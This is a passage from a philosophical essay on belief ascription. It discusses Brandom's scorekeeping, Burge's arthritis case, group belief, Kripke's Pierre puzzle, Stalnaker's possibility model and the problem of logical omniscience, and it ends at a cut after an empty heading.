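Listeners also need to know how claims relate to one another. By saying "The train leaves at 11.40", Ana commits herself to "The train leaves before midnight". Her claim rules out "The train leaves at 11.20", in the sense that nobody can be entitled to both. Other claims support a conclusion without committing the speaker to it, as "I struck a dry match" supports "It lit". For Brandom, understanding a claim largely consists of knowing these relations.

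Everyone in a conversation keeps a record of what everyone is committed and entitled to, and the records can differ. Suppose Marta and Paul are both listening when Ana says three things at dinner. Marta knows nothing that counts against any of them. Paul noticed on his way that the footbridge is shut, and he thinks the walk now takes 35 minutes. Before he mentions this, their records look like this:

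| Ana's claim | Marta's record | Paul's record |
|---|---|---|
| The last train leaves at 11.40. | Ana is committed and entitled. Marta agrees. | Ana is committed and entitled. Paul agrees. |
| The walk to the station takes 20 minutes. | Ana is committed and entitled. Marta agrees. | Ana is committed, and entitled because she walked it last week. Paul disagrees. |
| I can stay until 11.15 and still catch the train. | Ana is committed and entitled. Marta agrees. | Ana is committed, and entitled given what she has heard. Paul disagrees. |

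On Brandom's account, we credit someone with knowledge when we take her to be committed and entitled to a claim that we also accept. So Marta thinks Ana knows all three things, while Paul thinks Ana knows only the first. Paul has also worked out that if Ana leaves at 11.15 she will reach the station at 11.50, which Marta hasn't.

Then he tells them about the footbridge. Unless Ana can answer him, she loses her entitlement to the second and third claims, and so does Marta, who was relying on her. Ana withdraws both claims and leaves soon after eleven. Unlike a football match, a conversation has no referee whose score is the one that counts. Marta's record was wrong about the walk, and she found out only because somebody with a different record spoke up.

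Brandom uses these differences to explain the two kinds of report that came up with Ana's cousin. Paul can work out the consequences of Ana's claims by adding premises that she accepts or premises that he accepts. If he knows that her cousin is driving the last train, he can add this and report that Ana believes, of the train her cousin is driving, that it leaves at 11.40. This is a *de re* report. For a *de dicto* report, he can add only premises she would accept, so he can't mention the cousin. Similarly, we can say that Lois Lane believes of Clark Kent that he can fly, because *we* accept that he is Superman.

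### Believing everything that follows

Brandom distinguishes the commitments a person acknowledges from her consequential commitments, which follow from the acknowledged ones whether or not she has noticed. She acknowledges a commitment to a claim when she asserts it or uses it in deciding what to do.

We need both kinds to make sense of ordinary criticism. If a shopkeeper says that all his eggs are fresh, and a customer finds a bad one in the box she just bought, he can't defend himself by saying that he never mentioned that particular egg. But if being committed to something were enough for believing it, people would believe every consequence of what they say. Lance gives the example of someone whose simple mathematical beliefs entail Fermat's theorem, although she doesn't know that they do. If she believed all her consequential commitments, she would already believe the theorem, and so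 would mathematicians who had spent years wondering whether it was true.

If people believed everything that follows from their beliefs, anyone with inconsistent beliefs would believe every proposition, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway couldn't all be true, so he would have believed, for example, that the moon was made of cheese.

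So if beliefs are commitments, they must be closer to the acknowledged ones. But these can't be limited to what people have said or acted on, since Dennett's listeners already believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. A natural fix is to include whatever a person is ready to acknowledge. This also covers Ana's belief that the train leaves before midnight, which she would confirm at once if asked. The fix seems right, but readiness to acknowledge something is a disposition, and Ana has it whether or not anyone is tracking her commitments. The account therefore needs a fact about Ana herself, in addition to her standing among other people.

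### Arthritis in the thigh

The community may also help determine what a person's belief is about. Tyler Burge argued for this in 1979 with the example of a man who has had arthritis for years. The man has many true beliefs about it, for instance that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. Then he begins to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

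Burge compares him with an imaginary counterpart:

1. Before he saw the doctor, the man believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, and he was wrong.
2. His counterpart has the same body, the same history and the same sensations, but lives in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh.
3. When the counterpart says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. He has no beliefs about what *we* call arthritis.
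4. The two men are the same inside but believe different things, so what a person believes doesn't depend only on what is inside him.

The scorekeeping explanation is that by using a public word, the man commits himself to whatever follows from it as his community uses it, including that his thigh contains an inflamed joint. The doctor holds him to this, and he accepts the correction instead of protesting that he was using the word in his own way.

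Critics have doubted the first premise, arguing that the man may have had his own idea of arthritis all along and been wrong only about what the word means. We sometimes refuse to take people at their word. If someone says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, we assume he means some kind of juice. Burge discussed this sort of case himself, and thought it differed from that of a man who knows a good deal about arthritis and makes one mistake. His reply seems reasonable, though it leaves no sharp line between misunderstanding a word and having a false belief about the thing it refers to.

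Names work in a similar way. In an example Lance borrows from Saul Kripke, a person who knows nothing that distinguishes the physicists Feynman and Gell-Mann can still believe that Feynman will be at the party, and only Feynman's presence would make that belief true.

These examples don't show that believing is itself a public status. Speaks reaches a similar conclusion about content without any scorekeeping. On his "communitarian" view, the contents of people's beliefs derive from the contents of their perceptions and from what they are disposed to do, including with sentences that already have a meaning in their community. Fodor's followers can also accept Burge's conclusion if they say that the content of an inner sentence depends partly on how other people use the corresponding word. Similarly, a banknote can be kept in a drawer although its value depends on what happens outside the drawer.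 Burge's argument is a problem only for those who think that an inner representation has its content by itself.

### "Clinton"

According to Lance, philosophers have found it hard to explain two features of belief together. We distinguish a belief from a hope or a supposition by its effects on what the person does, but we distinguish one belief from another by its content, which depends partly on public language. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have trouble explaining content. Brandom can explain what Ana is committed to, but it is less clear that he can explain what makes her a believer.

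Suppose two people argue that junk food is bad for you, but one believes it and the other is playing devil's advocate. The believer will be inclined to avoid junk food, but both have to meet the same challenges and can give the same reasons, so Brandom's records would show no difference between them.

Someone might object that the devil's advocate's behavior at lunch will show that he doesn't believe what he defends. So Lance invents a character called "Clinton", who often makes claims he isn't prepared to act on, perhaps to see how people receive them. At a party, for example, he might say that the tap water isn't safe. He defends the claim as well as anybody could and gives it up if someone refutes him. If he wins the argument, he makes a point of asking for bottled water, because he can't bear criticism. He is never motivated by the claims he defends, but he makes his conduct fit whatever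 the group has accepted.

We would say that Clinton doesn't really believe what he says. But he meets his obligations as a speaker, and a scorekeeper who recorded only commitments and entitlements would find no fault with him.

Brandom could reply that people also acknowledge commitments by what they do, so a scorekeeper should note that Clinton drinks from the tap when he thinks he is alone. But his drinking from it would show only that he had failed to live up to a commitment, and believers do that too. A smoker may be convinced that cigarettes are killing her and still light another. To distinguish her from Clinton, we have to ask what is going on in them when they speak and act, for instance whether she is struggling with a conflict that he doesn't have.

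### Rooks and footballs

Lance wants to keep Brandom's norms and add what Clinton lacks. He thinks language is more like a sport than a game, though philosophers in this tradition often compare it to a game.

A rook in chess is whatever starts in a corner of the board and moves in straight lines. Players have used wood, plastic, people and electrical signals as rooks. We could define a "snook" as a rook that contains between 1.1 and 1.2 kilograms of metal, but this would be pointless because the weight makes no difference to the game. The rules also define a football's role, but the ball has to be a certain size and weight because football is about what players can do with their bodies. A written record of the moves captures nearly everything about a game of chess, while a record of the score and the ball's position would leave out most of what we wanted to see in a football match.

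Brandom thinks believers need inner states only the way bridge players need the cards in their hands. The unplayed cards matter because they affect which plays are allowed, but any cards with the right markings will do. Lance thinks a belief is more like a football, because a belief has a place in a public practice but must also be a physical state that guides what the believer does.

He needs to show that the practice itself requires this, or "belief" might be as pointless a category as "snook". He first considers that we argue with people to change what they do. If a man is waving his arms at an insect, we may tell him that this makes a sting more likely, and we expect him to stop once he agrees. So language could not help people coordinate their actions unless they generally acted on what they accepted. But Clinton also acts on what he accepts, if only to avoid criticism, so this isn't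 enough to distinguish him from a believer.

Lance's main argument concerns trust:

1. Most of the time, people accept what others tell them without argument, for instance their names or the time of day.
2. They have to. Nobody could check the reliability of everyone else independently, and if listeners dismissed whatever they hadn't checked, language could not help anyone to coordinate anything.
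3. But this default trust extends only to what speakers believe. If we learn that a woman has given us her date of birth just for the sake of argument, we stop taking her word for it.
4. What we then doubt is whether her claim came from a state that also guides her actions.
5. So the practice of giving and asking for reasons needs the category of belief, with both its public content and its effects on conduct.

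The argument works best for experts who can't fully explain their judgements. If a chess master says that white is better in some position, we may trust her even if she can't say why, but not if we learn that she is inclined to bet on black. Similarly, we trust someone who says there is a table in front of her because we think her eyes have given her a reliable belief. We wouldn't trust her if the sight of a table only made her want to argue that there was one.

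The third premise has exceptions. In a well-known example from Jennifer Lackey, a schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks it is her duty. Her pupils seem able to learn from her that humans evolved. Lance could reply that her authority comes from the biologists whose conclusions she passes on, and that they do believe what they say. This reply requires belief somewhere along the chain, but not in every speaker.

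Lance acknowledges a larger gap in his argument. If people could in principle spell out all their reasons, trust would be a convenient shorthand, and careful thinkers could do without the category of belief. He thinks knowledge depends too much on skill for anyone to spell out all their reasons, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports Marta's view less than she might hope. We want the chess master's words to come from whatever guides her bets. That could be a separate inner representation with the content "White is better", or thousands of connections that she uses to judge every position, and we could trust her equally in either case. Likewise, the bets of Rudolfo, the alien football fan, are good evidence that he isn't another Clinton, however he stores the rules.

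### Committees

If believing is mainly a matter of commitment, groups should be able to have beliefs. We say things like "The company believes the boiler is safe". This could mean that most people in the company believe it. Margaret Gilbert objects with an example of two college committees, one for food and one for the library, with the same members. Every member may think that the college serves too much starch, but the food committee can believe this while the library committee has no view on it.

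On Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". They are committed to speaking and acting together, as far as they can, like a single person who believes it. No member can cancel the commitment alone, and one who contradicts the group's view without adding "speaking personally" gives the others a right to complain. A group can believe something that none of its members believes, for example if they settled on it because it was the only view they could all tolerate.

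Voting shows how far a group's views can come apart from those of its members. Suppose a panel of three is investigating a railway accident. They have to decide whether the signal was red (p), whether the driver could see it (q), and whether both were the case (p and q):

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
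| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's beliefs are consistent, but if the panel believes whatever most of its members believe, it accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

A newspaper keeping score could fairly hold the panel to "p and q", which follows from two of its findings. But the panel has denied "p and q", so it can't be entitled to all three verdicts. To avoid this inconsistency, the panel might vote only on p and on q and accept what follows. It would then report that the signal was red and the driver could see it, although two of the three members think this is false. Philip Pettit and Christian List have argued that a group which keeps its views consistent in ways like this has views that we can't simply infer from those of its members.

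Some philosophers, including K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers, object that groups only *accept* claims and don't believe them. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, perhaps for a limited purpose, as a barrister may accept that her client is innocent. People can't believe that it is raining just because the belief would be convenient, but they can decide to accept a claim. A panel likewise decides its verdict by voting, and it may settle on one because its report is due.

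Gilbert replies that the objection depends on assuming that what is true of individual belief must be true of all belief. We shouldn't insist in advance that groups believe things the way individuals do, any more than we should insist that they have brains.

That is partly right, but we also need to distinguish commitment from belief in groups. Imagine that a company announces that its boilers are safe, and its spokesmen defend the claim well. Meanwhile, it sets money aside for lawsuits and has the boilers removed from its own offices. Like Clinton, the company is committed to the claim, but nobody would say that it believes it. Another company might make the same announcement, heat its own nursery with the boilers, and start an investigation as soon as a customer reported a leak. The case for saying that this company believes its boilers are safe seems much stronger. If so, a group can have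 beliefs, but a joint commitment isn't enough for it to have one.

Separate inner representations are also often easier to find in groups than in individuals, contrary to a common expectation. A committee's minutes often give each decision its own line, while it is hard to say whether Ana has a separate record of the departure time in her brain. But the minutes matter little if nobody consults them.

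### Creatures that make no commitments

When a dog trots to the cupboard where its owner used to keep the biscuits, we naturally say it thinks they are still there. But the dog has made no claim, and nobody can ask it for reasons or hold it to the consequences. Brandom connects belief with being the kind of creature that acts as though reasons matter to it. Elsewhere he stresses that a parrot can learn to say "That's red" in front of red things without understanding the words, because it has no idea what follows from them. Donald Davidson also denied that creatures without language have beliefs, though his argument concerns interpretation.

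A defender of scorekeeping can say that we speak of the dog's beliefs only by analogy with our own. But the analogy seems very close, since the dog went to the cupboard because it took the biscuits to be there, just as Ana hurried because she took the train to be leaving. The dog also has a state that actually guides what it does, which Clinton lacks. If we refuse to say that Clinton believes his claims, it is odd to insist that making claims is the essential part of belief. Speaks's view allows more easily for the dog's beliefs, because perceptions and dispositions to act can help determine what a creature believes even where there is no linguistic community.

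Infants are a harder case, because they grow into people who do make commitments. They start to point around their first birthday, when they have only a few words. Scarafone (2021), in *Creating a Common Ground*, imagines a boy, Johnny, who is doing a puzzle with his aunt. She points to the last piece, on the floor behind him, and he brings it to the table. A moment earlier he was playing with his father, who was throwing toys into a box. If his father had pointed to the same piece, Johnny might have thrown it in the box instead.

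On a view that goes back to Paul Grice, Johnny can respond like this only by working out what the person pointing intends. Scarafone doubts that infants can reason about other people's minds this way. He takes up Bart Geurts's idea that communication is the sharing of commitments. For Geurts, a commitment is a relation between two people and a proposition, in which one person is committed to the other to act on the proposition. By joining in the puzzle, Johnny and his aunt become committed to finishing it together, and this commitment gives her gesture its purpose. Johnny can act in light of the commitment without knowing that he has it, just as children can play a game before they know its rules.

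This is an attractive account of how infants communicate, but it is less convincing as an account of what they believe. A baby who lifts a cloth to get her toy seems to believe the toy is under it, even if nobody else is in the room.

Infants may also be able to *ascribe* beliefs. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for an object somewhere other than where she should have expected it. Many psychologists concluded that the infants were keeping track of her false belief. If so, people begin to ascribe beliefs long before they can ask anyone for reasons. Tooming (2016), in *Mental State Attribution for Interactionism*, describes a more cautious reading by Cecilia Heyes, who thinks the infants may have been reacting to unfamiliar arrangements of colours, shapes and movements. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that ascribing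 beliefs grows out of keeping score, but they don't refute it, because their interpretation is still in dispute.

### Ascriptions that change people

Tooming (2014), in *The Communicative Significance of Beliefs and Desires*, notes that philosophers usually assume we ascribe beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, whereas Victoria McGeer and Tad Zawidzki hold that we also do it to shape one another's minds and conduct. For example, a father who tells his two-year-old "You know we don't hit people", when she has shown no sign of knowing it, is doing more than reporting what she thinks. We often try to live up to what people tell us we think, which makes us easier to understand.

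Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and social rules make people so alike that they can usually deal with each other without thinking about beliefs. Lance similarly observes that at a crowded reception we get past a woman holding a martini without forming any theory of her mind. We start to wonder what people believe only when something odd happens, such as a guest suddenly flailing his arms.

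According to Zawidzki, people started ascribing beliefs because doing so helps to restore a speaker's standing. A hunter reports prey to the north, and the others go there and find nothing. If this keeps happening, they will stop relying on him. He may be able to repair some of the damage by explaining that he *believed* there was prey to the north.

Tooming thinks this can't be the whole explanation. We also ascribe beliefs to people who have done nothing wrong, such as a man who goes to a shop because he believes it sells milk. And the hunter could have defended himself without mentioning beliefs, by saying there were tracks leading north. Even odd behaviour often makes sense once we know what larger activity it belongs to. We can understand why someone is breaking eggs into a bowl just by hearing that she is making an omelette.

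Tooming prefers to start from Christopher Gauker's proposal that to ascribe a belief to someone is to make an assertion on her behalf. If a child sees that a Smarties tube contains pencils, and we ask her what a newcomer will think is in it, she should answer "Smarties", because that is what the newcomer would say in a conversation about the tube. We can also speak for people who would never say such things themselves. Someone might say on Juliet's behalf that the races are *not* equally intelligent, because she often behaves as if they weren't. Speaking for others in this way can be unfair, and people do use it to make their opponents look ridiculous. But the proposal explains why we agree or disagree with an ascribed belief, as we do with a claim.

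On Gauker's proposal, the ability to ascribe beliefs depends on language. Tooming disagrees. Some people whose grammar is severely impaired can still work out what others think. Gauker suggests that they may have kept an ability they first acquired through language, but Tooming finds this explanation ad hoc and instead extends Gauker's proposal to communication without words.

These accounts mostly explain why we ascribe beliefs, and they may all be partly right, but they don't explain what makes an ascription true. If a father often tells his daughter that she believes in sharing, she may eventually start to share her toys and to protest when other children don't. The ascription was false at first and became true partly because he kept repeating it, but what makes it true is the way she now thinks and behaves. If she shared only while he was watching, she would be like Clinton, and the ascription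 would still be false.

### Ana's standing at the dinner

Ana told her friend that the last train leaves at 11.40, so she is committed to that claim. Nobody at the dinner had reason to doubt her, so they could also treat her as entitled to it. Brandom's account therefore gives the right result for the ascription. The ascription also passes the test that Clinton fails, because whatever made Ana hurry down the street also made her say what she did about the train.

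But suppose that her friend had never asked. Ana looks at the timetable on her way to the dinner, tells nobody what it says, and slips out soon after eleven while the others are in the kitchen. She has made no assertion, and no guest has a commitment to record for her. She still believes that the last train leaves at 11.40. A defender of scorekeeping can say that she would have stood by the time if someone had asked, and that she acted on it anyway. Both points are correct, but they are about Ana and would be true even if nobody had kept a record of her commitments. They require something in her that connects what she would say with what she does, though not a separate item for the departure time.

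## Belief ascription and what is taken for granted

The guests at the dinner all take for granted that the station is where it was last week and that "the last train" means tonight's, though nobody has said so. Someone who didn't take this for granted would make little sense of the remark that Ana believes the last train leaves at 11.40. To presuppose something is to take it for granted without asserting it.

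Presuppositions might matter to belief in three ways that are easy to confuse. The truth of an ascription may depend on what the people making it assume. Ana may act mostly on things she takes for granted and has never stored as claims. Or some presuppositions may belong to a practice, such as travelling by train, rather than to the mind of anyone who takes part in it. Someone could accept any one of these ideas without the others, and they have different implications for Marta's view that Ana has a stored record of the departure time.

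### Pierre and the two cities

Saul Kripke's 1979 story about Pierre can make it seem that an ascription's truth depends on who is asking. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London. None of his neighbours speaks French, so he picks up English from them without translating, and he comes to agree that "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres is London, so he doesn't take back what he said in French.

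Holton (2005) sets out the principles that turn this story into a puzzle. The argument runs:

1. If a competent speaker sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection, he believes what it says. (This is the disquotation principle, which also caused trouble over Lois Lane.)
2. If a sentence is true, so is its translation into another language.
3. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", so he believes that London is pretty.
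4. He accepts "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.
5. So Pierre has contradictory beliefs.

But Pierre may be a leading logician who would never tolerate a contradiction. Logic can't show him his mistake, because all he lacks is a piece of information. The problem gets worse if we adopt a slightly stronger principle, that a speaker who isn't hiding his views accepts a sentence *if and only if* he believes what it says. Pierre doesn't accept "London is pretty", so by this principle he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But by step 3 he does, so we contradict ourselves in describing his beliefs.

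Both ascriptions are hard to give up. When Pierre lived in France, he was just like his compatriots who had heard that London was pretty, and he hasn't changed his mind since. In London he is just like his neighbours, apart from his French past. Kripke argued that this past can't deprive him of the belief he shares with them. If an electric shock wiped out his memories of France, nobody would hesitate to say that he believed London was not pretty, and it would be odd if the shock had given him that belief.

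The puzzle doesn't depend on translation either. The same difficulty arises within one language when someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and takes them for two men. Jones (2008), in *How we ascribe beliefs to others*, doubts that the puzzle even depends on sentences the believer accepts. If Pierre watched a film of London's parks and exclaimed "Quelle belle ville!" (what a beautiful city), we would naturally say he believed that London was beautiful, though he hadn't named it.

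Marta could say that Pierre has two inner names for London and a separate record under each. This would explain how a good logician could get into such a state. But it wouldn't answer Kripke's question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. We already knew that he would say one thing in French and another in English, and finding a record behind each remark wouldn't help us decide which remark to rely on.

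### Who wants to know?

Jones thinks the question has no answer until we know why someone is asking it. On his account, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a conversation if and only if it is a good answer to the audience's question. A good answer gives the audience the information they are looking for, given what they and the speaker already assume.

Suppose a tourist board official asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. She designed the brochure he saw in France, and wants to know whether he liked it and would recommend the sights to his friends. The true answer is yes. If a neighbour asks the same question to find out how Pierre feels when he walks round the district, the true answer is no. Kripke's readers already know everything Pierre would say and do. Jones rejects their question as not a "proper" one because they have nothing left to find out.

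This also explains why we would never say, without much explanation, that Pierre believes London is pretty and not pretty. Each half is a good answer to someone's question, but no single question has both as good answers. Jones thinks we reserve such reports for people whose thinking has gone wrong, such as a man who believes for religious purposes that the Earth is two thousand years old and otherwise believes that it isn't.

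The audience's assumptions matter as well as its interests. In another of Jones's examples, a woman hides behind a wall because Mike, whom she hasn't recognised, is about to throw a stone at her. To a listener who saw Mike in the street, "She believed that Mike was about to throw a stone at her" explains well why she hid, and seems true. A listener who thought Mike was at home would be baffled by it, and Jones thinks it would be false in that conversation.

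The audience usually makes no difference to whether a belief ascription is true. Someone who is ready to do everything that goes with a belief is ready to do whatever the questioner cares about, so the ascription is true in every conversation. Ana's belief about the train is an example. Jones suspects that philosophers concentrated on people like her and so came to think that the truth of an ascription doesn't depend on the audience.

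The account handles Pierre well, but it makes truth depend too much on usefulness. Jones considers a man who picks up an umbrella to return it to a friend. "He believes it's raining" may still satisfy someone who asks why he picked it up. Jones replies that this is a bad explanation because it would mislead the questioner about what else the man will do. But Jones can't give that reply when the questioner wants a prediction, because he holds that in such cases only the conduct the questioner is interested in counts. He needs that restriction to give the official and the neighbour different answers.

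Suppose Ana's host wants to know only whether she will leave soon after eleven, and a guest tells him that Ana believes her house is on fire. The host correctly predicts that she will leave then, but the ascription is false. An audience's interests can determine which of the things Pierre is ready to do, say and feel matter to an ascription, but they can't make it true if nothing about the believer supports it.

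Jones does not appeal to inner representations. But he points out that on Mark Richard's theory, the truth of an ascription also varies between conversations, yet still depends on a cognitive fact about the believer that exists before anyone reports it. So we can accept that the audience affects which reports are true of Pierre without deciding whether he has inner records.

### What a reporter can infer

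Reports may also be less exact than the beliefs behind them. In *Belief or consequences*, Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) propose that the words after "believes that" needn't give the content of any belief the person has. It is enough if the reporter could infer the claim they express by supposing that some of the person's beliefs were true, and she may add premises of her own.

Their main example is Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. We can truly say two things about her:

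- *Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7.* This follows from her two answers together.
- *Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5.* This follows from her first answer and our own belief that 1 + 4 = 5.

Mary never wrote either of these sums. But she doesn't believe every falsehood about numbers. She has no idea what an imaginary number is, and we can't truly say she believes that some number is imaginary. Tancredi and Sharvit therefore use a restricted kind of inference, which depends on the form of the premises, so that one mistake in arithmetic doesn't commit Mary to everything.

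The words in a belief ascription can also have the meaning the believer gives them. Suppose Hal thinks "prime" means "one less than a cube", and so calls 26 prime because it is one less than 27. It makes sense to say that Hal believes 26 is prime but doesn't believe it is *prime*, where the first "prime" has Hal's meaning and the second has ours.

This seems right about many everyday reports, including the one Ana's cousin makes about "my train". But the proposal needs a limit on what reporters may add. If they could add anything they believed, they could infer that Paris is in France from any belief of Mary's. The proposal is also less helpful with Pierre, because a reporter who knows that Londres is London can apparently infer from one of his beliefs that London is pretty and from the other that it isn't. Both reports then seem to come out true, whoever is asking.

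Tancredi and Sharvit's proposal allows many more true belief reports than beliefs, which may appeal to anyone who doubts that people have a representation for every belief we can ascribe to them. Mary needs no stored sentence "2 + 2 = 5". But Tancredi and Sharvit take the premises from her individual beliefs, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4, and they don't say what kind of thing those beliefs are.

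### The possibilities Ana leaves open

Robert Stalnaker's model of belief doesn't start from individual beliefs. He describes a believer by the possibilities she leaves open. A possibility here is a complete way things might be, or what philosophers call a possible world. A complete one would settle every question, but four that settle only two questions are enough to show how the model works:

| Possibility | When does the last train leave? | Is it raining at the station? | After Ana reads the timetable |
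|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.40 | Yes | Still open |
| B | 11.40 | No | Still open |
| C | 11.20 | Yes | Ruled out |
| D | 11.20 | No | Ruled out |

Ana left all four possibilities open before she looked at the timetable, and now she leaves open only A and B. In this model, a person believes whatever is true in every possibility she leaves open. The train leaves at 11.40 in both A and B, so Ana believes that it leaves at 11.40. It is raining in one and dry in the other, so she has no view about whether it is raining.

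Stalnaker identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true, so four possibilities give 16 propositions. Ana believes the four that include both A and B: that the train leaves at 11.40, that it leaves at 11.40 or it is raining, that it leaves at 11.40 or it is dry, and the trivial proposition that is true in all four possibilities. If a friend rings from the station to say that it is pouring, she rules out B. She then believes all eight propositions that include A, so ruling out one possibility has given her four new beliefs.

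For Stalnaker, Ana is linked to these possibilities partly by what she does, so nobody need look for four new items in her head. To believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it and the rest of your beliefs were true. At 11.05 Ana is still putting on her coat, with at least 20 minutes' walk ahead of her. If she wants to catch the train, this makes sense only if the train leaves after 11.20.

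The model also covers what Ana takes for granted. She sets off as if she had ruled out that the station burnt down this afternoon, though the thought has never occurred to her. Dennett's listeners had ruled out zebras in overcoats in the same way. Neither Ana nor the listeners need a stored denial of every strange possibility.

All of this is compatible with people having inner sentences. Ana's brain might rule out possibilities using a list, a map or thousands of connection strengths, and the table would be the same in each case. The model describes only which possibilities she has excluded, so psychologists would still have to find out how she does it.

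Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, describes a possibility that fits Pierre's beliefs. This account had seemed unable to describe Pierre, because there is no possibility in which London is both pretty and not pretty. In Lewis's possibility, Bristol becomes beautiful and is renamed in honour of Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres" and talk of its charms. London decays into slums, and Pierre ends up there. His experiences are the same as in Kripke's story. If someone persuaded Pierre that this was the real world, he would find that all his beliefs were true, and that might be the only thing that surprised him.

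So Pierre's beliefs are consistent. But London is ugly in this possibility, so what he believes can't be the proposition that London is pretty, even though the sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true. Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" don't always give the object of the belief. They may also reflect how the believer is connected to things around him. Someone on a distant planet with a mind exactly like Pierre's would have no beliefs about London, because he would have no connection to it.

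### Knowing all of arithmetic

If something is true in every possibility Ana leaves open, so is everything that follows from it. The model therefore has the awkward implication that she believes all the consequences of her beliefs, including those that nobody has worked out.

The worst case is arithmetic. The number 1729 is 7 × 13 × 19, so there is no possibility in which it is prime. On this view, Ana therefore believes that it isn't prime, even if she has never tried to divide it, and so does everyone else. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. People with inconsistent beliefs leave no possibility open, so they trivially believe everything. Treating all of someone's commitments as beliefs had the same problem.

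Stalnaker replies that a student who wonders whether 1729 is prime may be wondering whether the *sentence* "1729 is prime" is true. The sentence could have had a different truth value, because its words could have meant something else, so she has possibilities to rule out. But if she knows what the numerals mean and the rules of multiplication, these together settle that the sentence is false, so on the model she knows that too.

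He also replies that people don't have all their information in one place. Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street in Princeton, described in *Logic for Equivocators*, show how this might work. Lewis believed that the street ran within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway within 20 degrees of north-south, which would put them at least 50 degrees apart. Yet he also believed that they were roughly parallel.

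According to Lewis, his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. One contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained his belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and they never all guided him at once.

We can represent each fragment by its own set of possibilities. In one set the street and the railway both run roughly east to west, and in the other they both run roughly north to south. Lewis believed whatever was true in every possibility in at least one of the sets. On this account he believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, and he didn't believe that the moon is made of cheese. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

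Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends the approach for all cases in which people can use a piece of information for some purposes but not for others. For example, a man may be able to use information about where a light switch is to reach straight for it in the dark, but not to say which side of the door it is on.

Fragments can explain why people miss conclusions that require combining things they know separately, but they don't explain the student's ignorance that 1729 isn't prime. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from it by ordinary logic, and 1729 isn't prime in any possibility in any fragment. Stalnaker could combine his two replies by saying that the student knows the meanings of the numerals in one fragment and the rules of multiplication in another. Soysal criticises this use of fragments in *A Metalinguistic and Computational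 Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. She keeps the idea that mathematical ignorance concerns sentences and what they express, but combines it with a computational model of knowledge and belief.

That seems the more promising direction, because the student lacks a calculation. But it also brings back some of what Marta cares about. If ease of calculation matters to what someone believes, so does the form in which they represent numbers. Dividing 1729 by 7 is much easier than dividing MDCCXXIX by VII, though both describe the same possibilities.

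Talk of fragments may also only redescribe what it is supposed to explain. If our sole evidence that Lewis had two fragments is that he overlooked an inconsistency, we can't explain the oversight by citing the fragments. They would explain more if we could predict which situations would activate each one. Egan acknowledges that how to construct such models is still partly an open question. People who think the mind stores information in maps face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they seem to need several maps, and some way of relating them, to allow for inconsistent beliefs.

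Even with these additions, a fragment does not record just one belief. Two fragments were enough to account for Lewis's mistake, and each could have included any number of other beliefs about Princeton.

### Common ground

People in a conversation also keep track of what they jointly take for granted. Stalnaker calls this the common ground, a term he takes from Paul Grice, and again describes it using possibilities (*Common Ground*, 2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, the common ground corresponds to the possibilities in which everything the speakers presuppose is true. When someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, they add its content to the common ground. Once Ana has said that the train leaves at 11.40 and nobody has objected, her host can tell her "You'll have to run" without mentioning the train.

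As a simplification, we can treat the common ground as what the speakers commonly believe, meaning that they all believe it, they all believe that they all believe it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* lists many other labels, including "common knowledge" and "mutual acceptance", and warns that they can cause misunderstandings. The difference between belief and acceptance matters here because people can presuppose things they don't believe.

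In an example of Stalnaker's, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks "How old is he?" Bob could correct her, but he may prefer just to tell her the baby's age. They then carry on as if the baby were a boy, although Bob knows she is a girl. People can also presuppose something together that none of them believes. Courtiers who all privately think that the man on the throne is a usurper may still ask one another whether the king is in his study.

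Stalnaker's fuller definition allows for this. Something is common ground in a group if its members commonly believe that they all *accept* it. To accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose. For the length of a short conversation, Bob accepts that the baby is a boy. If he went shopping for her afterwards, he would act on what he believes.

So we can't infer what Ana believes from what her companions take for granted with her. The definition of common ground also uses the idea of belief, since it mentions what members of the group believe about one another. Common ground is therefore a pattern in several people's attitudes, and an account of it can't replace an account of what it is for one of them to believe something.

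### Things nobody doubts

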